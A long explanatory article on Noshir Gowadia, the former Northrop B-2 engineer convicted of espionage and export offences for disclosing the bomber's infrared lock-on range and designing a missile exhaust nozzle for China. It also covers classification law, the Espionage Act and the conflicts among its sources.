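# Noshir Gowadia and the sale of B-2 stealth exhaust know-how after leaving Northrop

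## The engineer, the B-2 and the rules on secret work

Noshir Gowadia, an Indian-born American engineer, helped design the propulsion system of the B-2, the US Air Force's stealth bomber, while working for the Northrop Corporation (now Northrop Grumman). In 2003, seventeen years after he left the company and six years after his security clearance ended, he began to design an exhaust nozzle to make a Chinese cruise missile harder for heat-seeking missiles to hit. He had also sent figures about the B-2 to prospective customers in Switzerland, Israel and Germany. The FBI arrested him in October 2005. A federal jury in Honolulu convicted him in August 2010 on 14 counts, including espionage and illegal arms exports, and a judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*).

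At his trial, Gowadia told the jury, "The basic know-how belongs to me," and said the product was the government's, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Accused spy denies selling data* (2010). Know-how here means skill and technical understanding that a person can use without consulting a document. Other employers also have reason to care how much of what he sold was know-how and how much came from papers he had kept. AI companies, for example, can guard their model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make a model work, but their researchers leave with whatever they remember.

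### The career and its disputed dates

Gowadia moved to the United States from Bombay. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that he was 18 when he moved. The Washington Times (2008) reported that he came in the 1960s for postgraduate work, for which 18 would be unusually young. He became a US citizen in the 1970s.

Northrop employed Gowadia for about eighteen years. The FBI dated his employment from November 1968 to April 1986, Vorsino reported in *Maui man is charged with selling B-2 bomber secrets*. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Accused spy sold nothing secret, defense says* (2010) gives his starting year as 1967. Kidwell, the historian of the Air Force's investigators, wrote in *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case* that he had Top Secret access throughout his time there.

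A second conflict, over when Gowadia left Northrop, is harder to resolve. When a person's access to a secret programme ends, a security officer debriefs them, and they sign a form that reminds them of their continuing duties. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in its *Order Denying Motion to Vacate, Set Aside, or Correct a Sentence* (2015), relied on a witness who had testified that Gowadia signed his debriefing form on leaving Northrop. The court dated the form to 30 June 1984, almost two years before he left according to the FBI. The form's date is probably right, since Gowadia used it too, although he mistook the form for one granting him access to the B-2, which he said he had never signed. He may have left one programme in 1984 and the company in 1986, but his lawyers' account suggests that he left the B-2 programme in 1986 as well. They argued in 2006 that flight tests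 had produced the disputed B-2 figures three years after he left the programme, and the bomber first flew in 1989. Whichever date is right, he had signed a reminder of his duties long before he approached a foreign customer.

After leaving Northrop, Gowadia continued to work on classified matters as a US government contractor until 1997, when his clearance ended, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In the early 1990s he was a contract engineer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, according to the criminal complaint cited in *Secrets sold* (Boylan, 2005). In 1992 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the Pentagon, gave him a contract to find ways to make jet engines' vapour trails less visible, then expanded the project without him.

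Gowadia took this badly. He wrote to officials and to his congressman, and he went to an air show in Singapore to look for work elsewhere. The prosecutor, Kenneth Sorenson, told the jury that Gowadia felt disrespected in America. Gowadia's lawyer, David Klein, said his client had wanted to get back on the project to save American lives. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Gowadia testified about the $2 million he had expected to earn.

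The sources also disagree about when he founded his consulting firm, N.S. Gowadia, Inc. In *United States v. Gowadia* (2014), the federal appeals court opinion upholding his conviction, Judge McKeown wrote that Gowadia started it shortly after leaving Northrop. Kidwell puts the start in 1999, after Los Alamos. Vorsino found a state record that dates the company's start in New Mexico to 2000. The business itself cannot have begun that late, because the FBI counted nearly $750,000 in gross receipts for the firm between 1999 and 2003, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *'Father' of the B-2* (2005). My best guess is that he began consulting in the late 1980s and formally set up the company around the time he turned to foreign customers, but no source confirms this.

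In McKeown's account, the firm served American customers for about a decade before it sold abroad, but in Kidwell's, it opened after its owner had lost his clearance and largely offered what he had learned before then. Its main product was a system for reducing the aircraft heat that missiles can detect, much like the one he had worked on at Northrop.

Gowadia claimed a larger role in designing the B-2 than the courts credited him with. He held up a model and told the jury that he had produced the conceptual design in 1981 and that "this entire geometry came from me". Vorsino quoted a Purdue University professor's web page that credited Gowadia with conceiving the "entire propulsion system". McKeown described him more narrowly, as "a lead engineer" of the system that suppressed the bomber's infrared signature. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote that he "contributed to" the propulsion system,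 and the FBI wrote that he helped develop it.

Some descriptions come closer to his own. In *Isle man accused of selling secrets*, Boylan and Perez (2005) quoted *Jane's International Defense Review* as saying that he led the team responsible for minimising the bomber's infrared signature. Boylan's account of the FBI complaint describes him as the principal architect of the propulsion system. But the *Jane's* article was about a product he was then promoting, and the complaint dates from before anyone had tested the evidence at trial. The charges did not depend on who invented what, so no court had to settle it. It is safer to describe him as one senior designer among others. An engineer in that position would know why the exhaust was shaped as it was, even if he never saw a measured figure for the finished aircraft.

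### Infrared signature and lock-on range

Anything warm gives off infrared radiation, and a jet engine gives off a lot, from both its hot metal and its exhaust. An aircraft's infrared signature is the heat radiation by which a sensor can detect it. A heat-seeking missile can home on a target only if its sensor, called the seeker, receives enough of this radiation to fix on it. Lock-on range is the greatest distance at which this happens for a given target. In the B-2 counts, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Maui man guilty in leak of B-2 secrets*, it meant how close an enemy aircraft would have to come before its heat-seeking missiles could target the bomber.

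The basic relation is in open textbooks. Radiation spreads out as it travels, so the amount that reaches each square metre falls with the square of the distance, and the air absorbs some on the way. At a distance R the seeker therefore receives I × t / R². Here I is the target's radiant intensity, the power it sends out in the seeker's direction, and t is the share that the air transmits. The seeker locks on if this is at least E, its threshold. Setting the two equal and solving for the distance gives

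R = √(I × t / E)

In an invented example, a target has a radiant intensity of 400 watts per steradian (a unit of solid angle), the air transmits half the radiation, and the seeker needs 2 millionths of a watt per square metre. Then I × t is 200, dividing by E gives 100 million, and the square root gives a range of 10,000 metres. If a better exhaust cuts the intensity to a quarter, 100 watts per steradian, the range halves to 5,000 metres. To cut the range to a tenth, the designer would have to remove 99% of the radiation.

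The halving is only approximate, because the share that the air transmits also depends on the distance. Real calculations must also account for the target looking different from behind than from the front, and for the background of sky or ground against which the seeker has to detect it. These complications don't change the general shape of the relation.

The relation also works in reverse. Someone who knows a seeker's threshold and the range at which it can lock on to a particular aircraft can work out roughly how much heat that aircraft shows: I = R² × E / t. They can then estimate the range for other seekers. A lock-on range therefore reveals a good deal about an aircraft, even though it is a single number that is easy to remember or put in a letter. The design knowledge used to lower I is harder to define. It includes general fluid dynamics and heat transfer, which universities teach,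 as well as the particular shapes and methods that worked on a secret aircraft. Much of the later argument in court was about where the general knowledge ended and the secret knowledge began.

### How something remembered can be classified

The US government classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. According to a US Department of Justice court filing on the current rules, a person must have an official finding of eligibility (the security clearance), a signed non-disclosure agreement, and a need to know the information before seeing it.

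Some programmes restrict access further. Officials "read" named people into such a programme and "read them out" at the debriefing. Stealth work was restricted in this way, and McKeown noted that the government controls it especially tightly. Gowadia testified that he had a code name on the B-2, Blueberry Milkshake, so that outsiders could not connect him or Northrop with the project.

Debriefing ends a person's access to classified information but not the duty to keep it secret. The standard form today is the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2013) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It covers classified information "marked or unmarked", including what people say aloud. An earlier edition, which cites the executive order in force from 1982 to 1995, has the same wording. Under the standard terms, the obligations last for life unless the government releases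 the signer in writing, and the signer must return classified material when the job ends. The two court opinions do not reproduce the agreement Gowadia signed, so its exact terms have to be inferred. He seems to have understood the duty, though. According to Boylan, he told agents on the day they searched his house that he knew the rules on handling classified information.

An agreement of this sort matters for know-how because documents are not the only thing that can be classified. President Clinton signed Executive Order 12958 in April 1995, and it applied, with amendments, throughout Gowadia's dealings with China. It defined information as "any knowledge that can be communicated" or documentary material, whatever its physical form. By its plain wording, this definition allows a fact in someone's memory to be classified in the same way as a fact on paper. The U.S. District Court for the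 District of Hawaii quoted the definition when it rejected Gowadia's last challenge to his conviction.

In practice, officials classify facts using a classification guide, which lists the secret facts about a programme and the level of each. The Air Force had one for the B-2. A figure that the guide lists as Secret is Secret wherever it appears, so a former engineer who types it into a new letter at home has produced a Secret document, even if nobody has stamped it.

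The order limited what officials could classify, which matters to anyone who wants to keep working in the same field. The information had to be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It also had to fall within listed subjects, such as weapons systems, technology relating to national security, or the vulnerabilities of defence systems, and an official had to judge that disclosing it could be expected to do damage. Officials could not classify basic scientific research that had no clear link to national security. Gowadia later relied on the ownership condition in court, arguing that what he worked out after his access to the programmes ended was his own.

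### The Espionage Act and the export rules

Prosecutors charged him under two sections of the Espionage Act of 1917. Both cover material "relating to the national defense", and neither uses the word "classified". The two categories overlap heavily in practice, but a jury must decide separately whether material relates to the national defense.

Section 793(e) makes it a crime for someone with unauthorised possession of such material to wilfully pass it to a person not entitled to receive it, or to wilfully keep it and fail to hand it over to the official entitled to it. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin printed the text under the wrong number, 793(c). The maximum sentence is ten years for each offence. The section lists documents, sketches, plans, models and notes, as well as "information". For information only, the possessor must also have reason to believe that it could be used to injure the United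 States or to help a foreign nation. As worded, the section therefore covers what people remember, but prosecutors must prove more about the speaker's state of mind. In practice, the ban on keeping material applies only to physical items, because nobody can hand over a memory. The retention count against Gowadia concerned documents.

Section 794(a) is the more serious charge. It applies to anyone who communicates or tries to communicate the material to a foreign government, or to someone acting for one, with intent or reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. Either is enough, so a defendant who thought he was doing the United States no harm can still be guilty. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment or, in some narrowly defined cases, death. The counts about Switzerland, Israel and Germany fell under 793(e), while 794(a) covered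 material that Gowadia gave to China.

The Arms Export Control Act, by contrast, forbids the export of military items and related help without a licence from the State Department, even if nothing secret is involved. The detailed rules are in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, and two of their definitions matter throughout the case.

"Technical data" is information, such as blueprints or instructions, required for the design, development, production, operation, repair, testing or modification of a defence article, which is an item on the government's munitions list. It also includes classified information about such items. The current regulations exclude information in the public domain and the general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. Anyone may therefore export the equation for lock-on range, though the values for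 a particular aircraft may well need a licence. The regulations also exclude basic marketing information on what an item does, and Gowadia relied on that exclusion in his appeal.

A "defense service" is help to a foreign person, including training, with the design, development, engineering, manufacture, testing, repair or use of a defense article. The definition covers help given in the United States or abroad, and it also covers supplying technical data to a foreign person. The munitions list describes kinds of item, including missiles, so the rule also applies to help with a missile that China builds for itself.

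This definition comes closest to covering know-how, because it depends on what the engineer does for the customer, not on whether he carries a document. However, McKeown recorded that on the main China export count, the trial judge told the jury the government had to prove that both the services and the data were outside the public domain. An engineer who travels abroad without papers, watches a foreign team's test and tells them from experience how to change their nozzle may need a licence for any part of that conversation that goes beyond publicly available information.

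## The offers to Switzerland, Israel and Germany

Gowadia called his firm's heat-reducing system AIRSS, short for Advanced Infrared Suppression System, and offered it for both military and civilian aircraft. McKeown wrote that its purpose was similar to that of his Northrop work, but she did not compare the designs. The FBI alleged in its complaint that he had drawn on his B-2 work to create the system, Boylan reported. Gowadia did not keep AIRSS itself secret. In 2004 *Jane's International Defense Review* published an article on a system that would make aircraft "virtually invulnerable to attack" by infrared-guided weapons, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin.

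### A paying customer in Australia

AIRSS had at least one buyer, the Australian government. Gowadia set up a company called NTech Australia in Canberra in June 2001, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal. Its magazine, *Flight International*, obtained government purchasing records showing at least ten payments to the company between September 2001 and April 2003, totalling just over A$1 million. Most of the money, A$858,000, was for a classified programme to demonstrate AIRSS for the Australian air force's C-130J Hercules transport aircraft. The government awarded another A$88,000 in August 2002 to study whether the system could be adapted to Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters, and A$60,000 in January 2003 for a similar study of the F/A-18 fighter.

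When Gowadia approached the Swiss about helicopters in October 2002, he already had a government customer and a two-month-old contract for helicopter work. Public descriptions of his letter focus on what he wrote about the B-2 and don't show whether he mentioned the customer or the contract. None of his convictions concerned the Australian work.

### The fax to the Swiss defence ministry

On 23 October 2002 Gowadia faxed a letter to an official at the Swiss Ministry of Defence, proposing to develop an infrared suppressor for the TH-98, a transport helicopter made by Eurocopter. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported from the trial that he supported the proposal by writing that he had created the B-2 and giving figures for the bomber's performance. The figures remain unknown because the public saw only a redacted copy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii recorded that the fax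 contained Top Secret information about a US defence system. The U.S. Department of Justice identified that information as the range at which infrared missiles could lock on to the B-2.

McKeown noted that nobody Gowadia contacted in the three countries, including the Swiss official, was authorised to receive classified information. Under section 793(e), an official of a friendly country needs authorisation just as an official of a hostile one does.

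Prosecutors charged Gowadia twice over the fax, once with an espionage offence (count 9) and once with exporting technical data without a licence (count 12). The judge imposed ten years for the first and twenty for the second, to run at the same time as the 32-year term for the China offences. She did the same for the matching pairs of counts about Israel and Germany.

In the court's summary of count 9, Gowadia's proposal to the Swiss official concerned the TH-98 Eurocopter, which he was offering to modify, while the Top Secret information concerned "a United States defense system". Kidwell, writing on an official Air Force website, mistakenly stated that Gowadia had provided "top secret information about the TH-98 Eurocopter". The summary mentions both subjects close together in one long sentence, which probably explains the mistake. Kidwell also listed the fax to the Swiss official separately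 from the three convictions over the B-2's lock-on range, although it was the subject of one of them, which could wrongly suggest a fourth disclosure.

The correction changes what sort of leak this was. Secret data about the helicopter might have been part of the engineering job Gowadia was proposing. But a lock-on range for the B-2 would not have helped design a suppressor for a helicopter, which has different engines and flies quite differently, so he included it for another reason.

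### The e-mails to Israel and Germany

The other two disclosures were e-mails to business people, one in Israel and one in Germany. McKeown wrote that both recipients worked for defence contractors. Neither she nor the district court named the recipients or dated the e-mails. In each e-mail, Gowadia proposed to develop infrared technology for a foreign commercial aircraft. He seems to have talked about the idea freely, since a neighbour on Maui told Boylan that Gowadia spoke of making airliners "invisible" to missiles.

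According to the district court, these e-mails contained information about US defence systems at the Secret and Top Secret levels, but the court did not specify which level applied to which e-mail. The plural "systems" could mean that he disclosed something besides the B-2 figure. However, the Justice Department said all three espionage counts concerned the B-2's lock-on range, and McKeown mentioned only infrared information about the B-2. The jury convicted him on espionage counts 10 and 11 and on the related export counts, 13 and 14.

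The recipients were private employees, unlike the Swiss official, but they were unauthorised for the same reason. A defence contractor's employee may hold a clearance from their own government, but that does not authorise them to receive American secrets.

At trial Gowadia argued that information about commercial aircraft could not be classified, because airliners are not "military plans, weapons systems, or operations", one of the subjects that officials may classify. Like the misreading of the Swiss fax, this argument confuses the subject of the proposal, an airliner, with the subject of the classified figure, a bomber. In 2015 the district court answered that information may be classified even if it could also be used on commercial aircraft.

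Gowadia made a stronger objection when he testified that the infrared data in the Swiss letter meant nothing without the measurement parameters, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Jury to deliberate fate of accused spy*. Such a figure is harder to use without them, but it can still be informative to someone who knows roughly which missiles are in use. Suppose a recipient knows the detection range but has to guess the threshold of the seeker it refers to, and guesses wrong by a factor of four. His estimate of the bomber's heat output will also be wrong by a factor of four. But range varies with the square root of these quantities, so his estimate of the range for a second seeker, whose threshold he knows, will be wrong by only a factor of two. Outsiders cannot judge how informative the figures in the letter were, because those figures are still secret.

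### Secret figures as a credential

In a written statement on 14 October 2005, the day after the FBI searched his house, Gowadia said he had disclosed classified information "to establish the technological credibility with the potential customers for future business", according to the FBI affidavit quoted by the Honolulu Star-Bulletin. He added that his personal gain "would be business".

Gowadia later said that agents had coerced his written statements, but his trial testimony about his motive was much the same. He told the jury that the figures in the Swiss letter were "just marketing statements to sell our capability" and that he had made them up. Both sides therefore agreed that the figures were meant as marketing, but disagreed about whether they were real and secret.

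A specific figure for the B-2's performance makes an engineer's claim to have created the bomber more believable, because it suggests that he had access to the programme and got results there. A customer might then pay him to get similar results on a different aircraft. An engineer who has spent his best years on secret aircraft has little else to show, since he can't produce the drawings and his former employer won't discuss his work. Anyone could make the same claim, and a Swiss official would have had no obvious way to check it.

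On this account, Gowadia hoped to sell mostly know-how. He sent the classified fact before there was any contract, more as a free sample than as the product itself. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the jury found him guilty of attempting to sell classified stealth technology to the Swiss government and the two businesses. This is slightly imprecise, because the three espionage convictions were for communicating the information, an offence he had committed whether or not anybody bought anything.

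Gowadia could have impressed a customer in other ways. He taught at American universities, and the Australian government had paid him for work on the same system he was selling. These credentials might have persuaded the Swiss less than a B-2 figure, but he could have offered at least his teaching record without disclosing anything secret.

On appeal, his lawyers also tried to use the letters' commercial purpose in his favour, arguing that the trial judge had not required the government to prove that his material fell outside the exemption for basic marketing information. McKeown rejected this. The trial judge had told the jury about the exemption, and his lawyers had agreed to the instructions. The jurors still convicted him on the export counts, so they evidently did not accept that putting technical data in a sales letter turns it into marketing information.

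It is less clear whether Gowadia took the B-2 figure from memory or from a document. A single range is easy to remember for sixteen years, but McKeown recorded that Gowadia told agents he had kept classified material and used it for business purposes. Neither court traced the figure in the three messages to a particular document. They did not need to, because the offence was sending it.

### The wider marketing that the FBI alleged

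The FBI believed that Gowadia made many more offers than these three. Its agent Thatcher Mohajerin described the evidence in his search warrant affidavit, which the district court summarised in 2015. Papers in a container that Gowadia had shipped from Singapore to Honolulu included proposals to create anti-missile technology for Israel, Australia and Singapore. In August 2004 Gowadia told the head of an Italian company that he had information on advanced infrared suppressors. The FBI also obtained e-mails in which he offered his firm's suppressors to people in Germany, France, England, Australia, Singapore, Italy, "Arabia" and Africa.

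The most serious allegation in this group concerned two e-mails with an attached document on using AIRSS to protect the C-130H, another version of the Hercules. Mohajerin stated that the document contained Secret material from a special access programme, which is restricted to named people. If he was right, there were secrets in Gowadia's sales literature for AIRSS as well as in the figures he used to advertise his past work.

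The criminal complaint, filed about two weeks after the search, added allegations of teaching abroad. According to Boylan, the FBI alleged that Gowadia had given stealth secrets to eight countries. The FBI named none of them, but "Country A" is plainly Switzerland, because the date and description match the Swiss fax. In "Country B" he allegedly taught a two-day course in December 1999 from classified material on his laptop. According to the complaint, he admitted to agents that he had disclosed classified information there. He allegedly gave further classified help in "Country C" on several occasions.

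None of this is as well established as the three convictions. A judge can issue a search warrant on a fair probability that agents will find evidence of a crime, which is far less than a jury needs to convict. Gowadia later claimed that Mohajerin had described five unclassified documents as Secret. The district court did not decide whether he was right, because it found enough in the rest of the affidavit to justify the search. The jury convicted him on fourteen counts, none of them for the 1999 course or for offers to France, Italy, Singapore or Australia. The e-mails do show that he was looking for customers in many countries, which fits his own account of his motive. But an offer to sell a suppressor is not a disclosure of secrets, and for most of these countries the public record contains little more than the offer.

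Mohajerin also pointed to more than $250,000 in wire transfers from Switzerland and Australia in 2002. Gowadia kept accounts in Switzerland and had his foreign earnings sent there, so the Swiss transfers could have come from any of his customers, not necessarily the Swiss government.

### What the recipients did

Neither the Swiss government nor the Israeli and German businesses hired him, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. No known published account covers what the three recipients did with the material, or whether any of them reported him to their own authorities or to the Americans. The two court opinions and the Justice Department's announcement do not mention a reply or a report. A warning from Switzerland cannot have started the investigation. *Trial of accused spy begins* (Dooley, 2010) reports that Sorenson, the prosecutor, told the jury that the FBI had opened an intelligence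 inquiry into Gowadia in 1999, which was three years before the fax.

The Australian work did not last either. FlightGlobal reported that the air force had planned to fund AIRSS for its Orion patrol aircraft, a project worth between A$5 million and A$20 million, and was understood to have shelved it. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin reported that Sorenson told the jury an expected Australian deal had fallen through and left Gowadia short of money for his mortgage. Sorenson may have been referring to the AIRSS project, and the dates fit his account reasonably well. The last Australian payment that *Flight International* found was in April 2003, the year Gowadia signed a contract to build a luxury house on Maui. He made his first trip to China that July.

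## The exhaust nozzle designed for China

Gowadia had probably been writing to people in China for months before he flew there in July 2003. The sources disagree about when the contact began. Dooley reported that Sorenson told the jury Gowadia approached the Chinese government in 2003. McKeown dated the start of the relationship to around the time of the Swiss fax, in October 2002. *Isle man gave China stealth tech, feds say* (Boylan, 2006) reported that prosecutors dated the conspiracy from January 2002. These accounts are consistent if Gowadia exchanged e-mails with the Chinese side in 2002 and offered to design something in 2003.

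How far money explains what he did depends partly on when he was first in touch with China. According to Sorenson, Gowadia was "desperate" in 2003 to pay a mortgage of $14,000 a month. In 2002 he had not yet signed the contract for the house, and the Australian government was still paying him. If he was already in touch with China in 2002, the mortgage may explain why he took on the nozzle work, but it does not explain the first contact.

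Prosecutors also said the conspiracy ended in January 2006, but Gowadia had been in custody since 26 October 2005. Gertz (2006), in *China bought bomber secrets*, wrote that China paid for technology supplied "through January", but Gowadia could hardly have supplied any from a detention centre. The work more likely stopped around the time of his last trip, in June 2005.

### The intermediaries

Gowadia dealt with China through two men, Tommy Wong and Henri Nyoo (Gertz spells the name Nyo). In the November 2006 indictment, prosecutors described Wong as an official of China's State Bureau of Foreign Experts. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Sorenson later based much of his closing argument on e-mails among Gowadia, a business associate, and someone the government believed to be a Chinese intelligence officer. The newspaper named neither correspondent, but Wong's government post makes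 it more likely that he was the officer and Nyoo the associate. When prosecutors rewrote the charges in October 2007, they described the person who received Gowadia's files as a Chinese agent, whom they did not indict.

Gertz described the Foreign Experts Bureau as a centre for research and development on Chinese fighter aircraft and cruise missiles. He may have confused the bureau with the people it introduced Gowadia to. An office with that name would presumably arrange visits by foreign specialists. The Washington Times noted that Chengdu, where some of the meetings took place, has an aircraft design institute. Wong reportedly met Gowadia, paid his expenses and got him across the border, which fits the role of an arranger.

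According to McKeown, Gowadia agreed in the e-mails to brief Chinese officials on aircraft "propulsion" and "survivability" (an aircraft's chances of getting through enemy defences). He also agreed to design certain aircraft parts for a fee.

### Six trips in two years

Gowadia made six trips between July 2003 and June 2005, and the Chinese government paid for all of them. Boylan, citing the indictment, reported that Gowadia met officials in Hong Kong, Chengdu, Shenzhen and Beijing, often on government premises. The published accounts give dates for only some of the trips. The first was to Chengdu, probably at the end of July 2003, since the file for a presentation he was charged with giving has 31 July in its name.

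Prosecutors alleged that on 22 April 2004 Wong met Gowadia at Hong Kong airport and arranged for him to enter mainland China without a passport stamp. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, Gowadia had planned to visit Hong Kong and Singapore that month. An unstamped passport would have been consistent with that itinerary. On 23 June he travelled to Beijing with Wong and toured an aeronautical facility where Chinese engineers were going to test the nozzles.

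Accounts of the passport differ slightly. Boylan wrote that Wong allegedly helped forge stamps, but CBS News' *Prosecutor* said border agents left the passport unstamped. McKeown supports the second version, writing that Gowadia often entered and left China without a visa or a stamp. She also wrote that he used e-mail accounts under false names while there.

As a cover story, Gowadia told people that he was working on "ship drag", the resistance of water against a large ship's hull. At trial he admitted that he had not been doing this in China and had said so only to avoid being hassled. After his conviction he returned to the story, claiming that he had gone to market drag reduction for supertankers and propulsion for ferries. The district court responded by citing his trial testimony.

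His secrecy is evidence that he knew he was doing something wrong, but not that he thought the engineering was classified. He was also hiding foreign income from the tax authorities and helping a foreign country with a missile without a licence, which he would have needed even for unclassified work that was not already public.

### How the shape of an exhaust changes its infrared signature

The hot metal at the back of a jet engine radiates mostly backwards, while the exhaust plume is also visible from the side. The plume radiates mainly at the wavelengths typical of hot carbon dioxide and water vapour, and the same gases in the surrounding air absorb some of that radiation before it reaches a heat-seeking missile.

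Mixing the exhaust with outside air cools it. In a hypothetical example, a kilogram of exhaust at 800 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) mixes with a kilogram of air at 300 kelvin, and the mixture settles at about 550 kelvin. The heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a metal wall that cools from 800 to 550 kelvin radiates (550/800)⁴, or about 22%, as much heat. An infrared seeker's lock-on range varies with the square root of radiant intensity, so if that wall were the whole target, the range would fall to a little under half. A real seeker detects only part of the infrared spectrum, so the numbers would differ, but cooling the wall would still shorten the range.

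The shape of the outlet affects how quickly the exhaust mixes with outside air, because hot gas meets cold air only at the edge of the jet. For a given area, a circle has the shortest edge. A square has about 13% more, and a flattened rectangle has more still. A flat jet is also thin, so outside air reaches its middle sooner. If the duct also leaves no straight line from the outside to the hottest metal, the heat sensor of a missile behind the aircraft has no direct view of that metal.

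These changes all have drawbacks. Exhaust gas loses energy as it rubs along walls and turns corners, which reduces thrust and therefore range. Flat walls bulge under a pressure that a round pipe withstands easily, so they need to be stiffer and heavier. Changing the outlet also changes the pressure upstream in the engine, so a nozzle that suits one engine may make another run badly. Beyond these textbook principles, an experienced designer has a sense of how much thrust to give up for how much cooling, and of where a design is likely to go wrong.

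### From lectures to test results

On his visit to Chengdu, Gowadia gave Chinese engineers and officials a presentation on exhaust systems that emit little heat. Prosecutors alleged that he received $15,000 for one of his presentations in China and that the slides contained classified information. The jury acquitted him over the first presentation, dated July 2003, so the claim that he gave away secrets there remains unproven.

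Gowadia then designed what the October 2007 indictment, as quoted by the district court, called "a low observable exhaust nozzle" for a Chinese cruise missile. "Low observable" means hard to detect by radar, infrared or other sensors. The charges concerned heat, although Boylan and Gertz both wrote that the nozzle would hide the missile from radar. In his account of the charges, Gowadia described the nozzle as rectangular, a shape he called pointless on such a small engine. He discussed the work in e-mails between trips. Prosecutors charged him over an attached file analysing how shape affects the flow, but the jury acquitted him on that count too.

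The next stage was testing, and the U.S. Department of Justice listed "test support and test data analysis" among the services Gowadia provided. Kidwell wrote that Gowadia visited a testing facility "to identify design flaws and technical deficiencies", which could refer to the nozzle, the facility or both. Gertz, citing the 2006 court papers, wrote that he helped Chinese designers improve their facilities for testing and measurement. That help may have been worth more than any one nozzle shape, because a more accurate test rig helps with every later design tested on it.

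Gowadia reported the results in a PowerPoint file called "studyresults". According to the Justice Department, the presentation covered the missile's nozzle and evaluated how well a redesigned one worked. The redesign implies at least one round of design, assessment and revision. In his own defence, Gowadia acknowledged analysing the exhaust flow of "the Chinese nozzle", in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's paraphrase, but testified that he had used publicly available information.

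His last known major deliverable was "Answers - 20 Mar 05", a document he e-mailed to his Chinese contact. It seems to be the computer file in which, according to the Justice Department, he predicted the infrared signature of the Chinese missile with his modified nozzle and how it would fare against an American air-to-air missile. McKeown identified the American weapon as an AIM-9 class missile, a heat-seeking type that US fighters carry. The prediction concerned the range at which the American missile could lock on to the Chinese one, but Gertz misreported the allegation, writing that Gowadia had helped modify a cruise missile "so that it can intercept U.S. air-to-air missiles".

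The jury convicted Gowadia of espionage over the "studyresults" presentation and the "Answers" file, and of exporting his services and data without a licence.

The name of the second file suggests that Chinese engineers had questions about their missile and Gowadia answered them. His lawyer, Klein, did not deny this, but told the jury that the answers were deliberately inaccurate and misleading, CBS News reported. A stolen blueprint would have been of limited use to the engineers, because the B-2 is a large aircraft with four engines and no American document could have listed the faults of a nozzle they had only just built or drawn. Florence Nakakuni, the US attorney in Hawaii, made the same distinction when she said that Gowadia "went beyond disclosing information to China" and "performed defense work in that nation".

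### Which steps needed papers

Neither court worked out which parts of the job Gowadia could have done from memory, because the charges did not depend on it. The judgments in the table are based on what each task involves.

| Work for China | Did it need American papers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Unclear | A specialist can lecture from experience, but he may have copied charts or figures |
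| Nozzle design | Probably not | It needed experience and data on the Chinese engine, though old design charts would have saved time |
| Test support | No | Spotting faults in a rig or a nozzle takes experience |
| Analysis of test data | Probably not | The measurements were Chinese, and he supplied the interpretation |
| Prediction of the missile's infrared signature | Unclear | Open methods give a rough answer, while a better one may need data from past programmes |
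| Prediction of lock-on range | Unclear | It needed a figure for the sensitivity of an American seeker, which he could have remembered, looked up or guessed |

Lock-on range is the most interesting of these. Gowadia could estimate the missile's radiant intensity from the Chinese work and find the air's transmission in open references. But the seeker's threshold is a property of an American weapon, and an accurate value for a modern one is unlikely to be in a textbook. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported after the verdict that his work for China used classified data about American infrared devices and skills he had gained as a defence contractor. Neither the newspaper nor the courts explained whether he remembered the data or had it in a file.

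There is some evidence that he used files. Sorenson told the jury that, well after Gowadia was charged, American experts had found hidden data "embedded" in electronic records that he had shared with the Chinese. Dooley's report does not explain what the data were. This can happen innocently when someone pastes a chart into a presentation and the underlying table of numbers is copied with it. If that happened here, Gowadia may have given away more than he intended, and he took it from a computer. His admission that he had used classified material in his business also suggests that he used files, though in the published extracts he did not say which customers he had used it for.

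In another written statement, which McKeown quoted, he admitted sharing "military secrets" and "technical knowledge" that he had acquired over many years on American systems such as the B-2. He later disowned his written statements, but this one suggests that he saw the secrets and the knowledge as separate, and that he had supplied both. The nozzle seems to have depended mostly on the knowledge, while a specific secret would have helped most with the prediction about the American missile.

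### What China paid

The Justice Department said China paid Gowadia "at least $110,000", both in its announcement of the verdict, *AFOSI instrumental in B-2 spy conviction*, and at sentencing. Prosecutors had used the same figure in 2006. But Sorenson gave the jury a figure of $83,890, which came from bank records that Liechtenstein handed over about two years after the first indictment. Newspapers rounded it to $84,000.

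The two figures may measure different things, since the Liechtenstein records would show money that passed through Gowadia's foundations there but not money he brought home himself. According to Boylan, prosecutors alleged that he smuggled payments into the United States in various ways, and once declared $10,000 as meant for an antique desk. The indictment also mentioned two bills to China, for $19,500 and $20,000, and the $15,000 for a presentation. No published account adds the individual payments up to either total. The safest reading is that investigators traced about $84,000 through the foundations and believed he had received at least $26,000 more.

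Kidwell gave a far larger sum, writing that Gowadia received about $2 million for the cruise missile work and for other secrets he disclosed about the B-2's propulsion. Her figure is hard to believe, even though it covers more than China. The recipients of the B-2 figures never hired him, and even if the nearly $750,000 in gross receipts that the FBI counted for his firm had all been payment for secrets, adding China's $110,000 would give well under half of $2 million. Hidden accounts could in principle explain the gap, but the figure is more likely an old estimate. In November 2006, before investigators had the Liechtenstein records, Gertz reported that they thought Gowadia had received as much as $2 million, some of it still in foreign accounts.

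Gowadia had hoped for more than the $110,000 he got, which would have covered about eight months of his $14,000 monthly mortgage payments. He told the Chinese that his work was worth $800,000, and later said that he had expected $400,000. Sorenson also alleged that the Chinese had plied Gowadia with "sex and money", citing e-mails that mentioned three women.

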